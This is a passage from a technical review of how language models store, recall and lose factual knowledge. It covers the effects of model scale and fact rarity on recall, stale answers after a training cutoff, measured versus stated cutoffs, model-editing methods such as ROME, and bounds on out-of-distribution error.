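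Training also puts rare facts at a disadvantage. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's average effect on the parameters is proportional to how often the fact appears, and that later updates from common text can overwrite what the model learned about it.

### A test with scholarly references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program called SourceVerify checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of 8,913 references, and another language model judged whether each was relevant. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of ratings, and it never passed an invented reference as real.

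The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Eight of the nine references that Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled less well-known papers. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

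$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula explains 60% of the variance, and size alone explains 42%. The function σ is S-shaped. It is nearly flat for very small models on obscure topics and for very large ones on popular topics, and nearly straight in between.

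On the straight part of the curve, a tenfold increase in model size adds about 0.224 to the quality score within the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in the literature on a topic adds about 0.080. A topic with a thousandth as much literature therefore scores about 0.24 lower (3 × 0.080). Making up the difference takes about 12 times as many parameters (0.24/0.224 = 1.07 tenfold increases). A model with 8 billion parameters would do about as well on a topic with a million papers as a model with 94 billion parameters would on a topic with a thousand papers.

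The figure of 12 is rough because it combines a slope for Llama models with one for all four families. The formula's coefficients, both from the full set, give about 9. Near the top of the curve, raising a score takes a much larger increase in parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published rounded coefficients give 33 trillion.

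The number of works is also an imperfect measure of how often a model has seen a topic. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, and a topic with more papers also has more facts to learn. Listing ten references may also be harder for small topics. Ten references are nearly a third of the catalogued works on rural school dropout, but fewer than one in 100,000 of those on climate change, where a model can choose the most famous. Some of the effect of S may therefore come from small topics having fewer right answers. Models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, so training matters too. The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, but the other four authors ran the comparison with human reviewers.

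### Facts that models store but fail to recall

When a model invents a reference, the real one may be missing from its weights, or stored there but not recalled. Calderon and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a fact was encoded, meaning held in the model's weights, they gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to just before the answer. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question that replaced the last sentence. They took eight responses to each task and counted the fact as encoded if more than half were correct on either task. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without the Wikipedia text, two asking for the club and two for the band. The model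 had to get more than half of its responses to each question right. They ran the recall test with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Across 13 models, the larger ones mainly encoded more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but a larger share of the remaining errors were failures of recall. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking.

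Rare facts were much harder to recall, even when the model had encoded them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of the pages. The figures below for Gemini 3 Pro are approximate and calculated from their percentages.

| Per 100 facts | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Encoded and recalled directly | 84 | 60 |
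| Encoded, further facts recalled with thinking | 11 | 19 |
| Encoded but still not recalled | 4 | 16 |

On the less popular pages, the model had encoded about six facts that it could not directly recall for every fact it was missing. If the table is right, making encoded facts easier to recall would help much more than encoding the few that are missing.

The scoring rules exaggerate this, however. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all four right only 66% of the time. Answers about the same fact are far from independent, so the actual distortion is smaller. The rules also make the difference between popular and rare facts look smaller for encoding and larger for recall. GPT-5 still failed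 on 17% of its encoded facts when the questions asked only in the original order, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the failures of recall.

A large model might also guess the answer from the Wikipedia passage. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and turned thinking off for the encoding test. The smallest Gemma model failed on 85% of the facts when given the same passages, so the answers aren't obvious from the text, though a larger model could still make better guesses.

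Thinking helped mainly with facts that a model had encoded. Models built to think recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also made answers more consistent across the eight responses, so the gain doesn't come from trying more varied answers until one is right. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. The benefit is surprising for questions like where Oasis first played, which need no chain of reasoning.

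### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues described in 2024 how a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?", which they called the reversal curse. A common explanation is that training teaches a model to predict the next word. Training on a sentence that starts with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk makes the model more likely to produce the club's name after the band's, but does little to help it produce the band's name after the club's.

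In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues take this to show that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

That doesn't follow, because if Oasis is one of the options, a model can recall where each band first played and choose the one that matches, using only the link from band to club. Thinking may work in the same way, with the model generating likely bands and checking each of them. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2, which fits either explanation. If the reverse link is missing, developers need training text that states facts in both orders, but if it is only hard to reach, better post-training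 might be enough.

### Facts more obscure than Wikipedia's

Calderon and colleagues note that Wikipedia's facts are relatively prominent, and developers are likely to favour it when choosing training text. A model could have encoded 95% of Wikipedia's facts and still contain no information about the village doctor.

Li's questions cover rarer facts, in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest include questions about the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of computer scientists with a few dozen citations. For the scientists, a model had to name the person's field and something checkable, such as a paper or co-author. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing strength. Li put each question in the tier of the first model that could answer it, and put questions that all six got wrong in tier 7.

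A tenfold increase in model size added about 30 percentage points in tier 4 but only about 2 in tier 7. The best models answered 22–28% of tier 7 correctly, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. These scores are low partly because of how Li chose the questions, so they don't measure what share of all obscure facts models get wrong. They do show that the near-complete encoding found for Wikipedia facts doesn't extend to all facts. Tier 7 scores may start to rise faster in models larger than the open ones, as scores on easier tiers did at smaller sizes.

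Li didn't test encoding separately, but a comparison of 30 pairs of models with and without thinking gives indirect evidence. Thinking helped most in tiers 3 and 4 and not at all in tier 7. Since thinking mostly recovers encoded facts, this suggests that the facts in tier 7 are largely missing from the weights. In tier 6, thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 16.5% to 46.4%, so that model probably stores many obscure facts that it can't recall without thinking.

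Refusals make these scores harder to interpret, because Li counts "I don't know" as a failure to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in tier 5, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. The newer model scored 21.5 points lower overall, though it may have just as much knowledge.

The results also depend on the scoring method. Li's first version penalised wrong answers and reported scores near zero in tier 7 for every model. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) then found in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the scoring did not match its description, and Li removed the penalty. Li also uses the scores to estimate the sizes of closed models, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Accuracy rose with model size under every scoring rule Li tried, so that finding is more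 reliable than the size estimates.

Failing to store a fact and failing to recall it may not be fully separate problems. In Smith and colleagues' account, a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. A hundred words from the original page give the network much more context than a short question does, and could raise a weak signal above the interference. The model would then recall a common fact in answer to almost any question about it, but a rarer fact only with help from context or thinking, and it might not recall a fact it saw once at all. This would explain why larger models improve both encoding and recall without removing the gap between popular and rare facts.

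### What kind of data would help

Large changes in training data and methods between 2023 and 2026 did little to improve models' rare knowledge at a given size. Li found that among 100 open models released in that period, accuracy on rare knowledge at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, was about 2 points a month.

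Li's explanation is that better methods can make reasoning more compact but cannot compress arbitrary facts. That is true of a model that is already full, but if Allen-Zhu and Li are right about capacity, even a model with 7 billion parameters has room for far more than the facts in Li's test. The more likely obstacle is that web text keeps repeating the same popular facts, as Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of datasets suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li found that starting each training document with the name of its source website, such as wikipedia.org, significantly increased the amount of knowledge a model stored, because the model learned which sources were rich in facts.

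More text about a subject helps a model learn a fact only if the text states that fact. Kandpal and colleagues looked at questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. For these questions, the number of documents that mentioned just one of the two no longer predicted accuracy. Li found a similar pattern with names and dates. For prominent institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. A model that gets the year wrong would probably learn more from a few dozen documents that state it than from another thousand about the bridge's traffic.

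## What happens when facts change after training, and can retraining keep up?

When an office changes hands after a model's knowledge cutoff, the model will probably keep naming the old holder. This is stale recall, an answer that was true in the training data but no longer is.

### How fast facts go out of date

Many databases store a start date and an end date with each fact. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate test questions from such databases in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. They rely on the rule that a country and a role together determine one name at any given moment, though that name can change over time.

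The simplest model of staleness assumes that every fact has the same chance of changing in each short period, however long it has already held. Call the rate of change λ. A fact survives a short time dt with probability 1 − λdt, and multiplying over many such steps gives a survival probability of e^(−λt). The share of facts that are out of date after time t is therefore

$$s(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

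If people hold an office for four years on average, the turnover rate λ is 0.25 per year. A model whose data ended 18 months ago would then be out of date on 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31%, of those offices.

The result is slightly different if every holder serves exactly four years and the terms start at evenly spread dates. The share of holders replaced t years after the cutoff is then t/4, which is 37.5% after 18 months and 100% after four years. These are the highest shares possible with an average tenure of four years, as long as the cutoff falls at an arbitrary point in people's terms.

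Suppose 90% of facts never change and the other 10% change at a rate of 2.5 per year, or about every five months. The average rate is still 0.25 per year, but this mixture soon behaves differently from a set of facts that all change at that rate.

| Time since cutoff | All facts change at 0.25 per year | 90% never change, 10% change at 2.5 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1% out of date | 1.9% out of date |
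| 9 months | 17% | 8.5% |
| 18 months | 31% | 9.8% |
| 4 years | 63% | 10% |

In the mixture, nearly all the fast-changing facts are out of date within 18 months, and the outdated share grows slowly after that. Halving the lag from 18 months to nine therefore removes only 13% of the outdated facts in the mixture, compared with 45% in the first case. Removing half of the mixture's outdated facts would mean cutting the lag to about three months. An average over all facts can also understate how often users get wrong answers. If they mostly ask about fast-changing facts, a model with 10% of its facts out of date could be wrong most of the time.

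Judging whether a fact has probably expired requires knowing when it became true. The models that Kim and colleagues tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, often got this date wrong. One correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign. On average, 21.7% of responses combined a right answer with a wrong date, an error that checking only the answer would miss.

An old answer can also be correct. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules issued between 1969 and 2025. Each amendment takes effect on a stated date, and the earlier version of the rule still governs goods imported before then. The best of nine recent models averaged 68.5% accuracy, even though some of the tests supplied the correct documents. When a prompt contained the wrong version of a rule, the best model detected this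 only 26.7% of the time.

### Why the effective cutoff comes early

A model can keep giving an outdated answer even when its training data includes the change. Suppose newspapers mention whoever holds a ministerial post 100 times a month. If one minister serves for eight years and her successor takes over three months before the training cutoff, the training text contains 9,600 mentions of her and 300 of the successor. A base model that reproduced these frequencies would name the successor only about 3% of the time, unless something in the prompt pointed to a recent date.

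Training data also covers the most recent months thinly. People go on writing about an event for years, so text collected in January contains only a small part of what they will eventually write about December. Web crawls add to the problem by collecting old pages again. Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that models' effective cutoffs differ from their stated ones, partly because developers fail to remove duplicates and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains so much outdated text.

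In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, around seven for each week. They chose events that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death, and told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't have the answer. DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

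A model's scores should drop sharply for events after its training data end. The researchers located these drops with an algorithm that splits the scores into periods with different averages. It penalizes each extra split, so it ignores small fluctuations.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
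| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking the models for their training cutoffs did not give reliable answers. Grok-4 gave November 2023, which was a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. GPT-OSS-120B also declined to answer only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, and it got most of the others wrong.

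Pęzik and colleagues call the earlier of two drops in Claude Sonnet 4's scores a partial cutoff. They suggest that the model's main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023 and that later training added a limited amount of newer text. In February 2023, its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, while the share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47%. If a refusal scores zero, the average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 both before and after, so the drop came from more refusals rather than less accurate answers. Having less training text from that period could cause this, but so could post-training that made the model more likely to decline questions about recent events.

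Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models all have their first drop within about a week of each other, though they come from four different developers. Perhaps the developers all used web data that thins out at that point, or perhaps the questions get harder. Grok-3 has no drop there, which is some evidence that the questions don't get harder.

A model's measured cutoff also depends on its size. The 4B version of Gemma 3 had its only drop in January 2024, four months before the 27B version's last drop. A small model stores so few recent events that its knowledge seems to end sooner.

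Stale facts can also affect answers to questions that don't mention time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention. It applied older, less protective American standards and expressed no doubt about them. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, four months after the model's measured cutoff.

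### Outdated names and invented names

When a model names the wrong office-holder, the name may be outdated or made up. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors using 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Wikidata gives the dates when each holder started and left. The paper sorts the answers into five knowledge states, shown here with examples from Llama 2 7B, whose training data end in September 2022.

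| State | Question | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable correct | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Obsolete current | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Stale recall | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

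Sharp owned Dynabook well before September 2022, so the cutoff doesn't explain that error. Wolf and Tuchel are both outdated answers, but the table lists them separately, apparently because Wolf was still governor at the cutoff while Tuchel had already left PSG. Bilić doesn't appear in Wikidata's list of Lokomotiva's coaches.

A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which of its answers are outdated. Elbadry and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. Entropy averaged 1.12 for stable correct answers, 1.99 for stale ones and 2.93 for confabulations, but the ranges overlapped heavily. A filter set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

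The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect facts that had changed since the cutoff. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on six models, while existing methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

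This is surprising, because a model's weights can't contain information about an event that happened after its training data ended. Further tests by Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the probe responds to competition between possible names. A football club that has had six coaches in five years leaves more competing names in the training text than a company that has had one owner since 1990. If the probe is responding to this competition, it estimates something like λ, the rate of change, which a model can learn from old text.

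They argue that the probe detects more than this. For facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, they gave both models the same prompts, and the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in 97.5–99.8% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, so the two probes might have learned to give high scores to different years. The researchers did remove this effect from the main results, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. Either way, a chatbot could use the probe to determine when to run a search, but the probe could not supply the new name.

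### When a model has seen the change but gives the old answer

The minister example suggests that mentioning a date should help, since text with recent dates mostly names the successor. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested this with 8,746 changes of office and four small open base models. In cases where a model stored the newer name but gave the older one a higher probability, starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer name 61–81% of the time. Detecting such cases automatically is still unsolved, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66 (0.5 is chance).

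*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on facts that had changed before the models' knowledge cutoffs, such as how many Amazon cloud regions support a certain search service. The questions, called evolveQA, come from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from the World Health Organization's outbreak reports. The models were generally less accurate on the changed facts than on unchanging facts from the same sources. The gap was 6 to 26 percentage points for Amazon, 8 to 31 for the outbreak reports and up to 27 for Microsoft. Llama 3.1 8B had no gap on the Microsoft questions, but it answered only about 17% of either kind correctly.

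Between 23% and 54% of the models' free-form answers were outdated. Nakshatri and colleagues then asked the questions that had received outdated answers again as multiple choice, and the models chose the current answer in 32–45% of cases, depending on the source. The researchers conclude that the models often store the newer fact but fail to recall it. Some of the correct choices must have been lucky guesses, so the true share of facts stored but not recalled is lower.

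A reform in Vietnam allowed a cleaner test. On 1 July 2025, the country cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the new map. Official tables give the right answer for every ward. The 11 provinces that stayed as they were serve as controls, because a model that starts giving different answers about them is guessing.

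Twenty of the models had learned about the reform. When a question mentioned it, they named the new province for at least half of the wards whose province had merged into another. But when the question gave only an old address and asked for its province, 14 of the 20 answered with the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent date raised that rate to 100% for six models.

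Using an old address in a question may prompt a model to answer with the old province, so the researchers also tried wards' post-reform names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old one for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

In the controls, adding a date to the question mostly worked as intended. It changed accuracy on unaffected places by no more than 3 points for most of the GPT, DeepSeek and larger Claude models that had learned about the reform. But when the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed many unaffected wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points.

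MiniMax-M3 had not learned about the reform, but its score on affected wards rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned it, probably because the model guessed which provinces had merged. When the question gave only a date, the score stayed below 10%. Test results can therefore overstate what a model has learned if the question names the event, or understate it if the question gives no date.

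The position of the date matters too. Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of cases. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never did. (Outdated passages in the prompt can also override newer knowledge, particularly in small models.)

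Models had learned much less about individual wards than about provinces. With no hint, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 correctly placed all 29 provinces that had merged into others. Even when the question mentioned the reform, they named the right new ward in only 40%, 65% and 46% of cases, respectively, though empty answers lowered some of these figures. Four weaker models, including GLM-5.3, placed most wards in the right province but got at most 4% of the new ward names right. Nobody could work out these names just from knowing that there are now 34 provinces. The names are rare facts as well as new ones, so models have the same trouble with them as with other rare facts.

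### Training further on newer text

Developers can train a new model from scratch on a newer collection of text, or they can continue pretraining the old model on new text alone, which is much cheaper. Continued pretraining risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training damages what the model learned before. Pęzik and colleagues give this risk as one reason major updates are rare.

A single training step shows how forgetting happens. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on new text, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest, and let g_old be the same for old text. Training takes a small step of size η against the gradient. If a share ρ of the training text is old text that developers mix back in, a practice known as replay, the loss on old text changes by approximately

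$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\left[(1-\rho)\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}+\rho\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\right]$$

When the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and training on new text raises the loss on old text. The term with ρ always lowers the loss on old text. With enough replay, that loss stops rising, but the model then learns less about the new text from each step.

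The harder decision is what to replay, because old text contains outdated facts along with everything worth keeping. Some forgetting is useful when facts have changed. In the minister example, suppose that a further year of news mentions her successor 1,200 times and never mentions her. Retraining from scratch on all the text would use 1,500 mentions of the successor and 9,600 of the minister, so the successor's share would be about 14%. Continued training on the new text with 5% of the old mixed in would use 1,215 and 480, so the successor's share would be about 72%.

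These figures only count mentions, and a model can also learn from context which mentions are recent. Developers could help by replaying mostly text about things that rarely change, such as grammar, mathematics and history. They could also put a date at the start of each document, so that the model can learn both names and when each was right. Allen-Zhu and Li's result with website names suggests that models can use such labels well, though the labels in that test gave sources, not dates.

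Training on new facts can also cause errors elsewhere. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which means they trained it briefly on a small set of examples, in this case questions with answers. The model learned facts that were new to it more slowly than facts it already stored. As it learned the new facts, it made more errors about things it had previously got right. One explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't store the fact.

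Developers do not have to put every change into the weights. *EvoWiki* (2025), which tested models on stable, changed and entirely new facts, found that continued training and document search worked better together than either alone.

### Editing one fact at a time

If only one fact has changed, retraining a whole network seems wasteful. Model editing instead tries to change the stored fact directly. Some methods add new parameters to hold the correction. Others fine-tune a small part of the network or train a second network to predict the necessary changes. The best-known method, ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022), finds the layer that matters most for recalling the fact and then rewrites part of that layer.

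ROME treats that layer as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject, such as a ministry, and multiplying it by the layer's weights W gives a vector v that represents what the model stores about the subject. To make the subject k* produce a new value v*, ROME looks for the new weights W′ that do this while changing the output for other subjects as little as possible. The solution is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

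where C summarises the inputs that the layer normally receives. Multiplying both sides by k* gives W′k* = v*, as required. For any other subject k, the output moves by a fraction of the same change, and the fraction is (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk divided by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. It is small when the two subjects have little in common but is rarely exactly zero.

The formula also shows why changing one fact doesn't automatically update the facts it implies. It changes what the model produces for the ministry, but a question about the new minister's job starts from a different subject, so the model may still give her previous job. Cohen and colleagues (2024) found in tests that editing methods often failed to update the facts implied by a change.

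Editing is less reliable than early results suggested, even for the edited facts themselves. Success rates were about 96% in earlier tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered incorrectly, edited in the right answers one at a time and then asked the questions normally. The six methods they tested had an average success rate of 38.5%, with a range of 1.2% to 61.1%. ROME's rate was 58.5%.

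Yang and colleagues traced the difference to how researchers had tested edits. The older tests repeated the exact question used for the edit and fed the model the correct answer word by word, so one wrong word could not lead to others. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for partial matches. The table shows ROME's score on Llama 3 8B as Yang and colleagues removed these aids one after another.

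| Change to the test | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| None (older test) | 98.5% |
| Put instructions before the question | 93.0% |
| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1% |
| Have another model judge the answer | 78.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

Letting the model decide when to stop made the biggest difference. After one edit, a model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Other edited models gave the right answer and then added something false. In these cases the edit stored the fact even though the output was bad, so 38.5% somewhat understates how many facts the methods inserted.

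Running many edits in sequence is a bigger problem. After 1,000 edits, average success across all the methods fell to 9.3%. The fine-tuning method FT-M did best, at 40.5%, but the models it edited scored only 0.4% to 20.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores its corrections in a separate module, left all the unrelated answers unchanged but succeeded on only about 2% of the edits.

Interference between edits probably explains part of this. If each edit shifts the output for an unrelated subject by 1% of its own size in a random direction, 1,000 edits shift it by about √1000 × 1%, or 32%. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1%, much worse than we would expect from this calculation, so the damage from successive edits must also compound somehow.

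Yang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models may tolerate more edits, and newer methods are designed to restrict each edit to directions that don't disturb stored facts. But the Vietnamese reform alone changed around 10,000 wards, ten times the number of edits that broke these models.

### What more frequent training can and cannot fix

Training more often shortens the lag between a change and the model's next chance to learn about it. Developers also need time to train, test and release a model. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, five months after its last measured drop. If a developer releases a model g years after its cutoff and replaces it T years later, the average share of outdated facts while people use it is

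$$\bar s=1-\frac{e^{-\lambda g}-e^{-\lambda(g+T)}}{\lambda T}$$

If officeholders serve four years on average and each model is released after a five-month delay, a model replaced once a year is out of date on an average of 20% of offices. Replacing it every three months reduces this to 13%. Even if the developer released a new model every day, with the same delay, the figure would be 10%. Past a certain point, shortening the delay before release helps more than training more often.

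Cutting both the delay and the interval to one month would leave only 3% of such offices out of date, but still 27% of facts that change every five months.

These figures assume that a model learns everything up to its stated cutoff, but GPT-OSS-120B's measured cutoff was ten months earlier than its stated one. By the formula for s(t), a model with a ten-month gap would already be out of date on about 19% of four-year offices at its stated cutoff. Better coverage of the last months before the cutoff could therefore help as much as several extra releases.

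However often a model is retrained, it cannot learn about events after its last update unless its training text announced them in advance. Vietnam's National Assembly approved the country's new provinces on 12 June 2025, almost three weeks before the reform took full effect, so a model whose data ended in late June could have learned the new map in advance. A model can also learn the dates of fixed elections and planned retirements beforehand, but it cannot learn of an unexpected resignation until after it happens.

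## Why do models fail on tasks unlike their training data?

A model may not need newer training text to play a game invented last week, as it would to know about an unexpected resignation. The game is an out-of-distribution task, which means it differs from the training examples in a way that matters for solving it. Errors on such tasks belong to the shift term of the error decomposition. Some are unavoidable because the available information fits several answers. Others happen even though the information is enough to determine the answer, because the model learned a rule that worked only on its training data.

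### When several rules fit the same examples

Suppose a program learns to read dates from examples like 4/4, which means 4 April, and 7/7, which means 7 July. These examples fit both a rule that puts the day first and a rule that puts the month first. But 3/5 means 3 May under the first rule and 5 March under the second.

More generally, suppose k rules fit the training data equally well but give k different answers on each new case. The program sees the same training data whichever rule is true, so it also gives the same answer. That answer matches at most one rule and is wrong under at least k − 1 of them. Averaged over the k rules, the program therefore errs on at least 1 − 1/k of the new cases. If these cases make up a share q of everything the program meets in use, then

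$$\text{average error}\ \ge\ q\left(1-\frac1k\right)$$

If a tenth of the dates in use have two different numbers, q is 0.1 and k is 2, so the average error is at least 5%. With ten rules it would be at least 9%. Choosing at random doesn't lower these minimums. As with Young's hidden bit, a million more examples of the same kind wouldn't help, but a single example like 25/4 would help because there is no 25th month.

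The 5% is an average over the two rules, so the program's error rate in any one country can differ from it. A program that reads the day first makes no errors on British dates and gets 10% of American dates wrong. If 90% of its documents are British, it gets only 1% of dates wrong overall. When the rules have different probabilities, the lowest achievable error is q(1 − p), where p is the probability of the most likely rule.

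David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem extends the argument to every possible rule. If 20 yes-or-no questions are absent from the training data, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to answer them all, and the answer to each question is yes in exactly half of these. Averaged over all of them, every learner gets half of the questions wrong. A learner that looks for patterns does better than that when the patterns continue, but it does worse by the same total amount when they break.

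The standard reply is that rules are not all equally likely in the real world. Nearly all of the million ways to answer would look as random as coin flips, and the answers to real questions rarely do. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data tend to have simple structure and that neural networks tend to favor simple patterns even before training. A model with a built-in bias toward the kinds of patterns found in its problems can therefore do much better than chance on new cases. The theorem still implies that this bias has to come from the architecture or from earlier training.

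François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles show how much suitable preferences among possible rules can help a solver learn from a few examples. Each puzzle typically uses two to six pairs of coloured grids to demonstrate a rule, such as making every object fall. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Many strange rules would also fit the examples, but people tend to think of the same one.

*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network from Cognizant's laboratory with some of these preferences built in. The network represents positions in two dimensions and learns from altered copies of the training puzzles. With 75 million parameters and about four hours on one processor, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The same approach solved about 17% of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, so the built-in preferences helped much less there.

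### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 how large the error in use can get when a classifier moves from one setting to another. Call the training setting the source, S, and the setting of use the target, T. For any classifier h in a family of yes-or-no classifiers,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda$$

Here ε is the error rate. The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between S and T. It is twice the largest such difference for any pair of classifiers in the family. λ is the smallest error, summed over S and T, that any one classifier in the family can achieve.

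Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target setting, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most d/2, and they can only disagree in the source where at least one of them is wrong. Writing this out gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\left[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)\right]+\tfrac12 d$$

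and the two errors of h* add up to λ. For example, a spam filter might have a training error of 4%, with 10 percentage points for half the divergence and 3 for λ. It would then err on at most 17% of the messages in its new setting.

The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error can be lower. In the date example, suppose the family contains just the two rules. They never disagree in training but disagree on 10% of dates in use, so half the divergence is 10 percentage points. Both rules have zero training error, and λ is also zero because one of them is right in both settings. The bound is therefore 10% for either rule, which equals the wrong rule's error but exceeds the right rule's error of zero.

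The bound is nearly useless for large networks. They are so flexible that some pair of them will agree on almost all the training questions and disagree on almost all the new ones. Half the divergence is then close to 100 points, however well the trained network does on the new questions. Developers can estimate the divergence without any right answers from the new setting, but they need some to estimate λ.

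### Shortcuts and models that agree until they are used

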